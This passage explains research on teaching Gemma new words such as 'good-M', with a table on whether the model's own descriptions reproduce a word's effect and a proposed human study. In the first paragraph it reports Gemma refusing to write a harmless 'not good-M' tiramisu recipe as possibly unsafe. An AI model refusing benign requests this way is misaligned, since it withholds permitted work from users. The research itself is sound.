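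Only the third test tried to convey a concept from the machine to people. Gemma rated its own answers, and the researchers trained a word, "good-M", on the answers it rated highest and lowest. When they asked for "extremely good-M" answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good-M" ones. When asked for an "extremely not good-M" tiramisu recipe, it refused on the grounds that the recipe could be unsafe. The refusal gives some indication of what Gemma treats as bad, but the difference in scores is small.

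In a follow-up paper (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, 2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked the model what its new words meant. They then replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description, or with a one-word synonym the model had suggested, and measured how much of the effect remained. In the table, 100 percent means the answers had as much of the quality as the training examples.

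| Quality of the answers | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of seven qualities | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The model's descriptions of the new word often worked nearly as well as the word itself, which is surprising because nobody had trained the model to describe it. The descriptions failed for the habit of saying "like", and single synonyms were much weaker.

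This test doesn't yet measure whether people understand a synonym. Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's answers from 43 sentences to 16 on average, and cut the median for Gemini, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym. It passes their test because both models respond to it, but a person who read that a model gives "lack answers" wouldn't know that they were short.

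A separate test would be needed to show whether people can use good-M. One group could read twenty answers, half of them good-M and half not, while another group received only the English word "good". Both groups would then see new pairs of answers and predict which answer in each pair Gemma would rate higher. If the first group did clearly better, good-M would have become a unit those readers could use, even if none of them could define it.
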